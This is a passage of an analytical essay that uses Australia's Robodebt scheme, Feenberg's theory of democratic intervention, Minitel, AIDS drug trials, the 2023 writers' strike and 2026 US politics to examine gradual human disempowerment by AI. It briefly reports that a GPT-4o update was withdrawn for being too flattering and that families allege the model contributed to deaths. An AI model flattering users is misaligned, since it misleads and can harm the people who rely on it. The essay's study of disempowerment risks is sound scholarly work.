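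Many people never had a real chance to respond. The department wrote to old addresses, and in trials in 2015 only about 40% of people made contact. Officials left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to go online. Some who did confirmed the annual total because it was right, without any warning that the system would then average it. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of everyone who had been through the online version.

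Moving the work to claimants also made the scheme look more efficient than it was. Suppose an official needs four hours to obtain somebody's old pay records, at a cost to the department of $200, and the claimant needs ten hours. If the department hands the job to the claimant, its accounts show a saving of $200, although the job takes six hours longer.

### Why governments serve their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues would not expect a democracy to treat its people this way while it still needed them. They apply the idea of implicit alignment to governments, which need citizens to pay taxes and to work as soldiers and officials. Governments also need most people to obey the law willingly, so that they don't have to police every tax return. Kulveit and colleagues add that autocracies in South Korea and Taiwan invested in education because of such needs and became democracies about two generations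 later.

Officials limit what a government can do to everyone else. They can refuse to join a coup, and a clerk can make an exception when a rule produces an absurd result. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to replace many officials with AI to save money, keep up with rival countries and gain firmer control. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to draft laws and even to find out what the law was.

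Their main evidence about states that depend less on citizens is from "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue. They argue that citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and that the ruler can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Norway and Oman show that institutions or the threat of revolt can still protect people. But oil states need human soldiers and officials, whereas a state that lived on taxes from AI companies might eventually not need them.

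In 2015 the Australian government got most of its revenue from taxes, including some paid by the claimants, so Australia was not a rentier state. Everyone with an averaged debt had worked during the period in question, because the system could only average earnings that appeared in tax records.

### Dependence, autonomy or weak bargaining power

Robodebt therefore counts against a simple version of the economic account, because people lost control over decisions about their own income while the state still depended on its citizens. A defender could answer that the state depended on Australians as a whole but not on the people affected, who made up less than 2% of the population and had no way to withhold anything as a group. The government didn't always need their compliance either, because it could deduct the money from their benefits, keep their tax refunds or take it from their bank accounts.

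This answer treats dependence as a matter of bargaining power, which an economist can easily accept. It explains why the government chose this group. If the scheme had sent false bills to large companies, their accountants and lawyers would have challenged them within days. But benefit claimants were just as weak in 2014, when officials still investigated before demanding money, so weakness alone can't explain what changed.

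One change was the demand for savings. The government elected in 2013 had promised to control spending, and it expected the 2015 budget package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years. The minister for social services, Scott Morrison, said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The weakness of claimants as a group and the minister's desire for savings may be enough to explain why the government targeted them, but not why it chose averaging.

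Feenberg's idea of operational autonomy helps explain Robodebt. The officials who designed it consulted no outside welfare organisations. They did not test the online screens with users, and they launched the full system without properly evaluating the trials. Consultation, user testing or a proper evaluation would each have brought in people who knew that casual workers don't earn the same amount every fortnight.

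However, the officials did have to answer to the cabinet and the law. Late in 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not comply with the legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet the following March did not mention averaging, and falsely stated that the new approach would not change how officials assessed income. Some officials thus escaped control from above by withholding facts, whereas Feenberg's concept describes managers who are free from control from below.

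The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) gives the agentic account some support. It finds that one senior official intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing the proposal in 2015, and that another intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. It clears four other people, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct, and refers nobody for prosecution, because key admissions would not be admissible in a criminal court. Dishonesty helps to explain how the scheme began and why it lasted. But neither official seems to have gained any lasting power from it, so this was not the kind of seizure of control that the agentic account describes.

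The critical account also needs a workable alternative. The old method was accurate, but at 20,000 reviews a year it would have taken about 43 years to examine the 866,857 mismatches the government wanted to examine from three financial years. The royal commission thought earlier reviews had probably found most of the money for those years, so the sensible alternative was to keep investigating the largest mismatches and leave the others alone. That would have worked, but it would not have produced the promised savings. Robodebt did not produce them either, because the department had overestimated the number and size of the debts and had to hire large numbers of temporary staff when the online system failed.

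An economist could call this a bad forecast. On Feenberg's theory, officials could make such a forecast because the people who would have to find the payslips had no part in deciding what counted as a cost. Weak bargaining power better explains who suffered, while operational autonomy better explains how such a crude method got past the design stage. Both explanations fit the evidence better than one based on the state's dependence on its citizens as a whole.

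An American use of AI could help separate them. In June 2025, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs public health insurance mainly for people over 65, announced WISeR, a six-year trial beginning in six states in January 2026. Private companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments, such as some skin substitutes and nerve stimulators, and receive a share of the spending they prevent. Licensed clinicians are supposed to make any final decision that a request does not meet the rules.

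Like Robodebt, the trial combines automation with a financial incentive to decide against people. But older Americans vote in large numbers, and their doctors have strong professional associations. If weak bargaining power was the main problem in Australia, wrongful refusals should be rare in the American trial, or stop quickly once they are discovered. If the design matters more, they should be most common where a company gains most by refusing, even though the patients are politically strong. Researchers could test these predictions by having independent doctors review a random sample of refusals.

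### Who stopped Robodebt

Claimants were the first to warn of the problem. By January 2017, newspapers and social media carried many reports of false debts, and the main association of Australian welfare organisations had written to the minister to explain the averaging error. The department paused the scheme to make improvements but kept using averaging. Ministers attacked the critics and insisted that nothing had changed.

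The Ombudsman's investigation then helped the scheme to survive. Officials supplied a new legal opinion that allowed averaging "as a last resort" but cited no legislation or case. They also gave a false explanation of why this opinion contradicted the 2014 advice. In April 2017, the Ombudsman reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and for years ministers cited the report when anyone questioned whether the scheme was legal.

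Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which can overturn officials' decisions, were harder to mislead, and several ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department obeyed each ruling in the case concerned but went on averaging other people's income. It could do so quietly because the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level. In 2018, one member's ruling drew on an article by a former member, Professor Carney, and persuaded the Department of Social Services to consult a law firm. The firm's draft advice arrived in August and also said that averaging was not permissible. Officials did not act on the draft or ask for a final version.

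Two claimants challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, *Masterton*, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. But the case led the government to consult the Solicitor-General, one of its most senior lawyers, who advised in September that averaging could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government settled the second case, *Amato*, and accepted a court declaration to the same effect. On 19 November, nearly five years after its own lawyers' first warning, it announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone.

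The class action began the same day. When the Federal Court of Australia approved the first settlement, it thought it unlikely that anyone could have brought the case if the law firm, Gordon Legal, had not agreed to charge a fee only if it won. The judge also found little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful, and said that one should usually prefer a "stuff-up" to a conspiracy as an explanation. The royal commission later published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Beach thought these documents made a much stronger case that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been reckless about it, especially from 2017 onwards.

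### If AI did the checking

Many people were in a position to object to Robodebt, and the royal commission was struck by how far public servants would go to please ministers who wanted savings. This weakens Kulveit and colleagues' argument about human officials. But the scheme also supports their argument, because it removed the officials who used to read the files. One of them would have seen at once that the claimant in the example had no job for half the year.

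Some checks might improve with AI. Claimants would still have a reason to complain, and a chatbot could have explained the averaging error in seconds to people whose debt notices gave no explanation. Cheap AI lawyers could also defeat the tactic the department used in *Masterton*, which was to cancel the debt when a claimant sued. If one claimant in a hundred sues, the department can still collect from the other ninety-nine, but the tactic becomes very expensive if half of them sue.

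Government lawyers are a harder case. An AI system could have written the 2014 warning, but the warning was not the problem. The royal commission found, as quoted by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, that pressure on the lawyer who wrote the 2017 opinion influenced its content. An AI system has no career to protect, but officials could ask it the same question in twenty different ways and keep only the answer they liked, unless the law required them to preserve the others.

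Tribunal members do not all think alike, and replacing them with AI would remove this less obvious protection. Suppose each member independently has a 20% chance of recognising that averaging can't prove a debt. If twenty members each hear one appeal, the chance that at least one recognises it is about 99%. If copies of a single AI system with the same 20% chance hear all twenty and reason in the same way, the chance is still only 20%. However, an AI tribunal that did recognise the flaw would rule against the department in all twenty cases, which officials would find harder to ignore than an occasional defeat.

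Much would depend on who controlled the AI. A tribunal could hardly act as a check on a department that could choose the tribunal's model, write its instructions or replace it after an unwelcome ruling. Human tribunal members and judges can be wrong too, but a department cannot quickly change how they reason.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, and several correspond closely to the three parts of meaningful control. It wanted departments to help people understand automated decisions by explaining them in plain language and letting independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. It called for a clear path to review so that people could get decisions changed. To make corrections last, it asked for important tribunal decisions to be published and proposed a body to audit automated systems. It also wanted officials to consult welfare organisations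 before changing the system. This is Feenberg's remedy, though the commission reached it by studying what had gone wrong, not from his work.

These remedies go further than those of the other two accounts. Giving claimants a share of the income from AI would have made them less vulnerable to a false debt, but it would not have helped them contest one. Removing the two dishonest officials might have stopped the scheme earlier, but another department could still have built a similar one.

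But the commission warned that its recommendations would depend on the will of the government of the day. The commission itself existed only because the government had changed in 2022. In ten months it obtained more than 958,000 documents. AI could have read them much faster than the commission's staff, but someone first needed the authority to make the government hand them over.

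## Public pressure on technology, from Minitel and AIDS trials to AI

Australians needed nearly five years of complaints, tribunal rulings and court challenges to stop Robodebt. Feenberg would call these democratic interventions, his term for protests, lawsuits, boycotts or user changes that alter a technology's design. The concept allows the critical account to explain how people might regain control as well as how they lose it. His two main examples are Minitel, a French computer network of the 1980s, and AIDS drug trials.

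### How the French turned an information network into a messaging system

In 1978, two civil servants, Simon Nora and Alain Minc, urged the French government to bring the country into the computer age through a national information service. The telephone company built a network called Teletel. Feenberg explains in *From Information to Communication* that similar networks elsewhere had failed because nobody wanted a terminal until there were services to use, and nobody would build those services until people had terminals. The company solved this problem by giving away the terminals, called Minitels. It delivered the first 4,000 in 1981 and more than five million within ten years. Prestel, a British rival, required people to buy a decoder for their television and had only 76,000 subscribers after five years.

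The Minitel's designers expected people to look things up on it. They gave it keys such as "Guide" and "Next Screen", and a keyboard too clumsy for touch-typing. Early official documents hardly mentioned messages between users.

Newspaper publishers changed Minitel before its users did. They feared for their advertising and independence, so they campaigned against government control of what people would read on the screen. After the Socialists took power in 1981, the telephone company could offer only the telephone directory, while anyone with a publisher's licence could connect a computer and sell services. The company billed the customers and shared the income. IEEE Spectrum's *Minitel* calls the result a public platform for private innovation.

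In 1982, hackers turned the technical support channel of a service called Grétel into a way for users to write to each other. According to *From the Information Age to the Communication Age*, the owners were furious at first, though Feenberg also describes their resistance as feeble and perhaps feigned. They soon adopted the invention and made a fortune. Competitors followed, many of them offering anonymous conversations about sex. In the summer of 1985, so many people were switching between messaging services that the national data network crashed, cutting off banks and government agencies. In 1986, students coordinated a national strike through a newspaper's messaging service. In 1987, messaging took up 40% of the hours households spent on the network, although only a minority of users took part. The telephone company eventually created a mailbox system for everyone with a Minitel.

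This is good evidence for underdetermination, because the same terminals and telephone lines could serve either purpose. It is weaker evidence that the public can overrule the owners of a technology, because messaging earned money for the services and the telephone company. Users pushed the owners towards a profit the owners had overlooked, and gained no formal say in how the company ran the network.

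### How AIDS patients changed drug trials

AIDS patients had far more at stake. In the mid-1980s doctors had no effective treatment for the disease, so an experimental drug was often a patient's only hope. According to Feenberg's *Alternative Modernity*, the technical code of medical experiments served scientific research and product testing. It protected people from exploitation by researchers but took no account of dying patients who wanted to take part.

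The standard experiment was the randomised trial, in which researchers assign patients by chance to a group that receives the drug or to a control group, which often receives a placebo. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, explain that chance evens out the differences between the groups on average. Usually neither the patients nor the researchers know who is in which group, so a patient with a year to live could spend that year unknowingly taking a placebo.

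Some patients shared their pills or had them analysed to find out what they were taking. Suppose 40% of untreated patients die within a year and a new drug reduces that to 20%. If a quarter of the control group secretly obtain the drug, the death rate in that group falls to 35%, and the measured difference between the groups shrinks from 20 percentage points to 15. Researchers would need about 70% more patients to detect it as reliably. Patients who thought a trial was unfair could therefore undermine it, which gave researchers a scientific reason to listen to them.

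AIDS spread through communities that had already organised to campaign for gay rights, so patients could act together quickly. Activists founded the protest group ACT UP in New York in 1987. The following year, more than a thousand people demonstrated at the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs for sale in the United States. Other activists studied virology and statistics. Treatment Action Group's *Pathogenesis Activism* reports that ACT UP's treatment committee wrote its own research agenda for an international AIDS conference in Montreal in 1989.

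The FDA began to let companies supply some unapproved drugs, while trials continued, to patients who could not join them. From 1992 it could approve drugs for deadly diseases on early signs of benefit, such as improved blood counts, if the company kept testing them. Patients also gained seats on the committees that planned government-funded trials. The Catholic Health Association's *AIDS and Changes in Clinical Research Methods* reports that in October 1992 Mark Smith of the Kaiser Family Foundation praised the changes in research practice and asked whether they would carry over to other fields.

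There are reasons to doubt that they carry over to AI. Drug companies wanted faster approval as much as the patients did, whereas people who want AI companies to slow down are pushing against the industry. Approval on thin evidence also left patients unsure what to take, and by 1994 some of the same activists were asking the FDA to insist on a larger trial before it approved a new drug.

### From a complaint to a new design

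Feenberg finds the same pattern in many such cases. People who share a technology usually don't see themselves as a group until a scandal, a breakdown or a change in attitudes makes them one. They then describe the harm in a mix of everyday and technical language. Experts translate the complaint into a specification that engineers can build to, and this results in a new technical code.

His example is the water crisis in Flint, Michigan. Residents noticed that their water looked and smelled wrong, and a scientist tested it and found lead. To a chemist, lead is an element with a certain atomic weight, but the residents saw it as an invader that threatened their children's brains and as a sign of racial discrimination. Words such as "health" and "security" let residents and experts talk to each other, because parents understand them and engineers can turn them into a limit on lead.

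The best result is a design that satisfies people who seemed to want incompatible things. Feenberg mentions the electric car, which serves both commuters and environmentalists. But the experts may be unable or unwilling to find such a design. In *Alternative Modernity* he compares two American movements of the 1970s. Expectant mothers persuaded hospitals to use less anaesthetic and to admit husbands to the labour room. Opponents of nuclear power faced an industry that had committed itself to unsafe designs in the 1960s and could not adapt. The public won there too, but got fewer reactors instead of better ones, and some owners went back to burning fossil fuels.

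The Minitel fits the pattern less well than the drug trials do. Its users did not come together over a shared harm, and the hackers changed the system themselves before any expert had translated a complaint into technical terms.

### Is Feenberg too optimistic?

Feenberg hopes that AIDS patients, environmentalists, Minitel hackers and others will eventually unite and gain a permanent say in how companies and governments design technology. Thomson (2000), in *From the Question Concerning Technology to the Quest for a Democratic Technology*, doubts this, because egalitarian movements tend to demand unanimity and then split. The AIDS movement did split, when the Treatment Action Group left ACT UP. Thomson also finds that Feenberg wavers between saying that people can steer technology wherever they like and saying that they can only recognise and support democratic changes when these happen to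 occur. The difference matters for AI, since separate victories over chatbots, welfare software and film scripts might not add up to control over the economy or the state.

Kirkpatrick admires Feenberg's project but traces some of Feenberg's confidence to Paris in May 1968, when Feenberg saw students and workers briefly take over basic functions of society. Kirkpatrick writes that for people who were there, the possibility of radical change can become an article of faith. He also warns that a theory with so many sources may combine ideas that do not fit together. Feenberg calls the combination eclectic but argues that he needs one set of ideas to explain particular designs and another to explain the power of capitalism.

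Kirkpatrick's warning matters in practice. Feenberg can attribute users' victories, as in France, to underdetermined design and their defeats to managers having too much operational autonomy. Both explanations may be true, but a theory that can explain either result afterwards does not predict which will occur. For that, Feenberg would have to state in advance the conditions under which public pressure succeeds.

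Feenberg answers unnamed critics who call him too optimistic by arguing that people forget the public's successes because engineers make them part of normal practice. Carmakers resisted demands for cleaner air until the law forced them to act, and now their engineers learn pollution control from textbooks. But campaigners against vaccines never persuade medical scientists, so their protest never ends and everyone remembers it. This bias is real, but an author who chooses case studies can easily overrepresent successes. A fairer test would take every organised complaint about a technology from a single year and follow each for a decade.

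The internet is a harder case for Feenberg than the Minitel. *No escape from the technosystem?* (Susen, 2020) reviews his 2017 book *Technosystem* and lists the problems the book finds with the internet: echo chambers, self-advertisement, manipulation of public opinion, and surveillance by companies and governments. Users won the right to communicate, but a few companies then took over the platforms where they do so. Susen also reports Feenberg's view that technical progress is irreversible while normative progress, such as a gain in rights or fairness, can be undone. If so, the public may lose what it has won over a technology while the technology remains. Feenberg answers that "human action, not technology, will decide the future of the Internet", which rules out fatalism but doesn't specify whose action will decide.

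### The resistance that AI scenarios leave out

Kulveit and colleagues have the opposite problem. Jedlička finds that their account leaves out some brakes on disempowerment, including the way people interpret events. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. A prediction about AI can also alarm people so much that they prevent it from coming true. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect a breakthrough in AI, possibly before one happens.

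Jedlička also expects organised conflict. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. AI threatens highly skilled people, who may be better at organising than those workers were. People who lose their jobs or their independence could form a movement against AI, and people whose income depends on AI companies or who have grown attached to AI companions could form another to defend it.

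Countries will differ as well. Jedlička suggests that the European Union, with its stronger social security and labour rights, may cope with job losses more easily than the United States, while China's Communist Party can control how companies use AI and what people hear about it. Early choices may also be hard to undo, as Britain's choice of railway gauge in 1846 was.

All this is plausible, but the historical examples prove less than Jedlička needs. The machine-breakers did not stop mechanization, and a failed revolt might even strengthen the order it attacked. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that today's protests are too small to halt AI.

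Kulveit and colleagues could also reply that AI may weaken the strikes, protests and revolts that Jedlička expects. Jedlička notes that their scenario relies on AI-enhanced security forces to hold off a revolution. They argue, too, that countries lose growth by restricting AI, which suggests that national differences would not last. This second reply is less certain, because a large bloc could give up some growth for a long time and remain independent, and then the disempowerment would not be global.

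A simple model suggests that both sides could be right at different times. Suppose people's grievance grows with the share of work that AI has taken over, while their leverage depends on the share they still do. The pressure they can exert is the product of the two:

| Share of work done by AI | Grievance | Leverage | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
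| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

Resistance would grow for years, as Jedlička expects, and then fade, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. It would be weaker if people reacted late. Suppose AI's share of work rises by 10 percentage points every two years, and people react only to changes that are six years old. Grievance then lags AI's share by 30 points, and pressure peaks at about 0.12, half its peak without the delay, when AI already does 65% of the work. If AI spreads twice as fast, pressure peaks at only 0.04.

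The model omits much, including elections and surveillance, so it may be too pessimistic about democracies and too optimistic about dictatorships. But it shows why the speed of the public's response matters as much as its strength.

### When public pressure works

The successful cases suggest five conditions, and gradual disempowerment does badly on most of them:

| Condition | AIDS drug trials | Gradual disempowerment |
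|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Patients were dying and knew which rules kept drugs from them | Each loss is small, and rising incomes may hide the total |
| Leverage | Researchers needed patients to take part | Institutions need people less and less |
| Time | Activists changed major rules in about five years | AI may spread faster than laws can follow |
| Reversibility | Officials could rewrite the rules | Lost skills and bargaining power may not come back |
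| Experts who respond | Doctors and patients both wanted drugs that worked | Many AI researchers are worried, but their employers are racing one another |

Public pressure needs especially long to work when a change costs the owners money. In 1816, Philadelphia consulted experts about exploding steamboat boilers. Boilermakers and shipowners resisted regulation, and Congress did not pass effective safety laws until 1852, after about 5,000 people had died. Engineers had known for years how to build safer boilers. The boiler case is probably a better guide to AI than the Minitel, because giving people more control over AI will often reduce somebody's profit.

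Feenberg's approach is weakest on irreversible harm, because he expects most interventions to come after the fact. A legislature can still regulate boilers after one explodes, but if people lose the ability to make the rules, they cannot repair that harm afterwards.

The obvious remedy is to give the public a formal role before release. But in his 2023 interview with McCarthy, Feenberg doubted that democratic interventions should be institutionalised, because technical work is specialised and slow. He thought protests, lawsuits and boycotts mattered more than bodies such as citizen juries. Yet in 1995 he had argued that when a system needs major changes after its release, its design process was probably flawed. His own example also supports a formal role. AIDS patients began with protests but ended up on the committees that planned new trials, where they could object before a trial began.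 They also had a target for their protests from the start, because the FDA could already keep a drug off the market.

### Writers, chatbot users and voters

The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 met most of the conditions. About 11,500 members of the Writers Guild of America stopped work for 148 days, partly over AI, and the studios had no other good source of scripts. Under the contract that ended the strike, AI cannot count as a writer, and text it produces cannot reduce a human writer's pay or credit. Studios must tell writers if any material they give them is AI-generated. They cannot require writers to use AI, but writers may choose to use it if the studio agrees.

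This is close to what Feenberg means by a new technical code. The writers changed the definition of authorship that studios use to calculate pay, rather than banning the technology or asking for a share of its profits. The change removed one reason to replace a writer with a machine. Screen actors won rules on digital copies of themselves later in 2023, and video-game performers won similar protections in 2025 after a strike of almost a year.

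However, the writers failed to settle whether AI companies could train their systems on scripts, and the guild only reserved the right to object. The contract also didn't require studios to commission a minimum amount of work. The guild later reported 42% fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in the season before. The strike and production cuts explain much of that fall, but the fall still shows that a rule about each script cannot protect writers if studios order fewer scripts. The contract ran only until 1 May 2026, so the writers had to bargain again when AI could do much more of their work. On the economic account, each round should go worse for them. If they keep the definition of authorship through several rounds while their leverage shrinks, that will be evidence that a new standard can outlast the bargaining power that created it.

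ChatGPT users had less leverage but got a faster result. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, an older model that many users had grown attached to. They protested, some cancelled their subscriptions, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. It later let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounded. But in February 2026 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and further protests failed. The users had understood the change and got it reversed, but could not make the reversal last because the company kept the only copy of the model. To keep access, they would have needed a contractual promise of support or a published version that others could run.

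The protesters also may not have been asking for more control. OpenAI had already had to withdraw one update to GPT-4o because it was too flattering, and by 2026 several families were suing the company, alleging that the model had contributed to deaths. Marcuse might have called the users' attachment to the model a false need. Feenberg would ask what the users were complaining about. Some missed a companion, and others missed a tool that suited their work. A company could help the second group without restoring the flattery. Public pressure can change a design and still leave people more dependent on the company that owns it.

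Voting is the most general form of leverage, because people can use it without working for an AI company or buying from one. In the American midterm elections of November 2026, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Democrats won both houses of Congress. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, in the newsletter Transformer, concluded that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that the industry's campaign groups did poorly, groups favouring AI safety did well, and strong legislation had become much more likely.

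This is the kind of feedback that Jedlička accuses the scenarios of omitting, and it came while most people still had jobs. It had not yet changed federal law. By early December, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet*, but none had passed. President Trump would normally have to sign any bill, and he said after the election that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". Campaigns had adopted AI themselves. By one count reported by Nieman Lab, they spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024.

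The voters complained mostly about harms they could see. Congress could make data centres pay for their own electricity, which would lower people's bills and remove a grievance without giving anyone more influence over AI. A bill by Senator Adam Schiff would go further by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That would give the public a regulator to petition, protest against or sue while a model can still be changed, much as AIDS patients had in the FDA. The bill would do less about models that a company uses only internally, unless the law counted internal use as a release.
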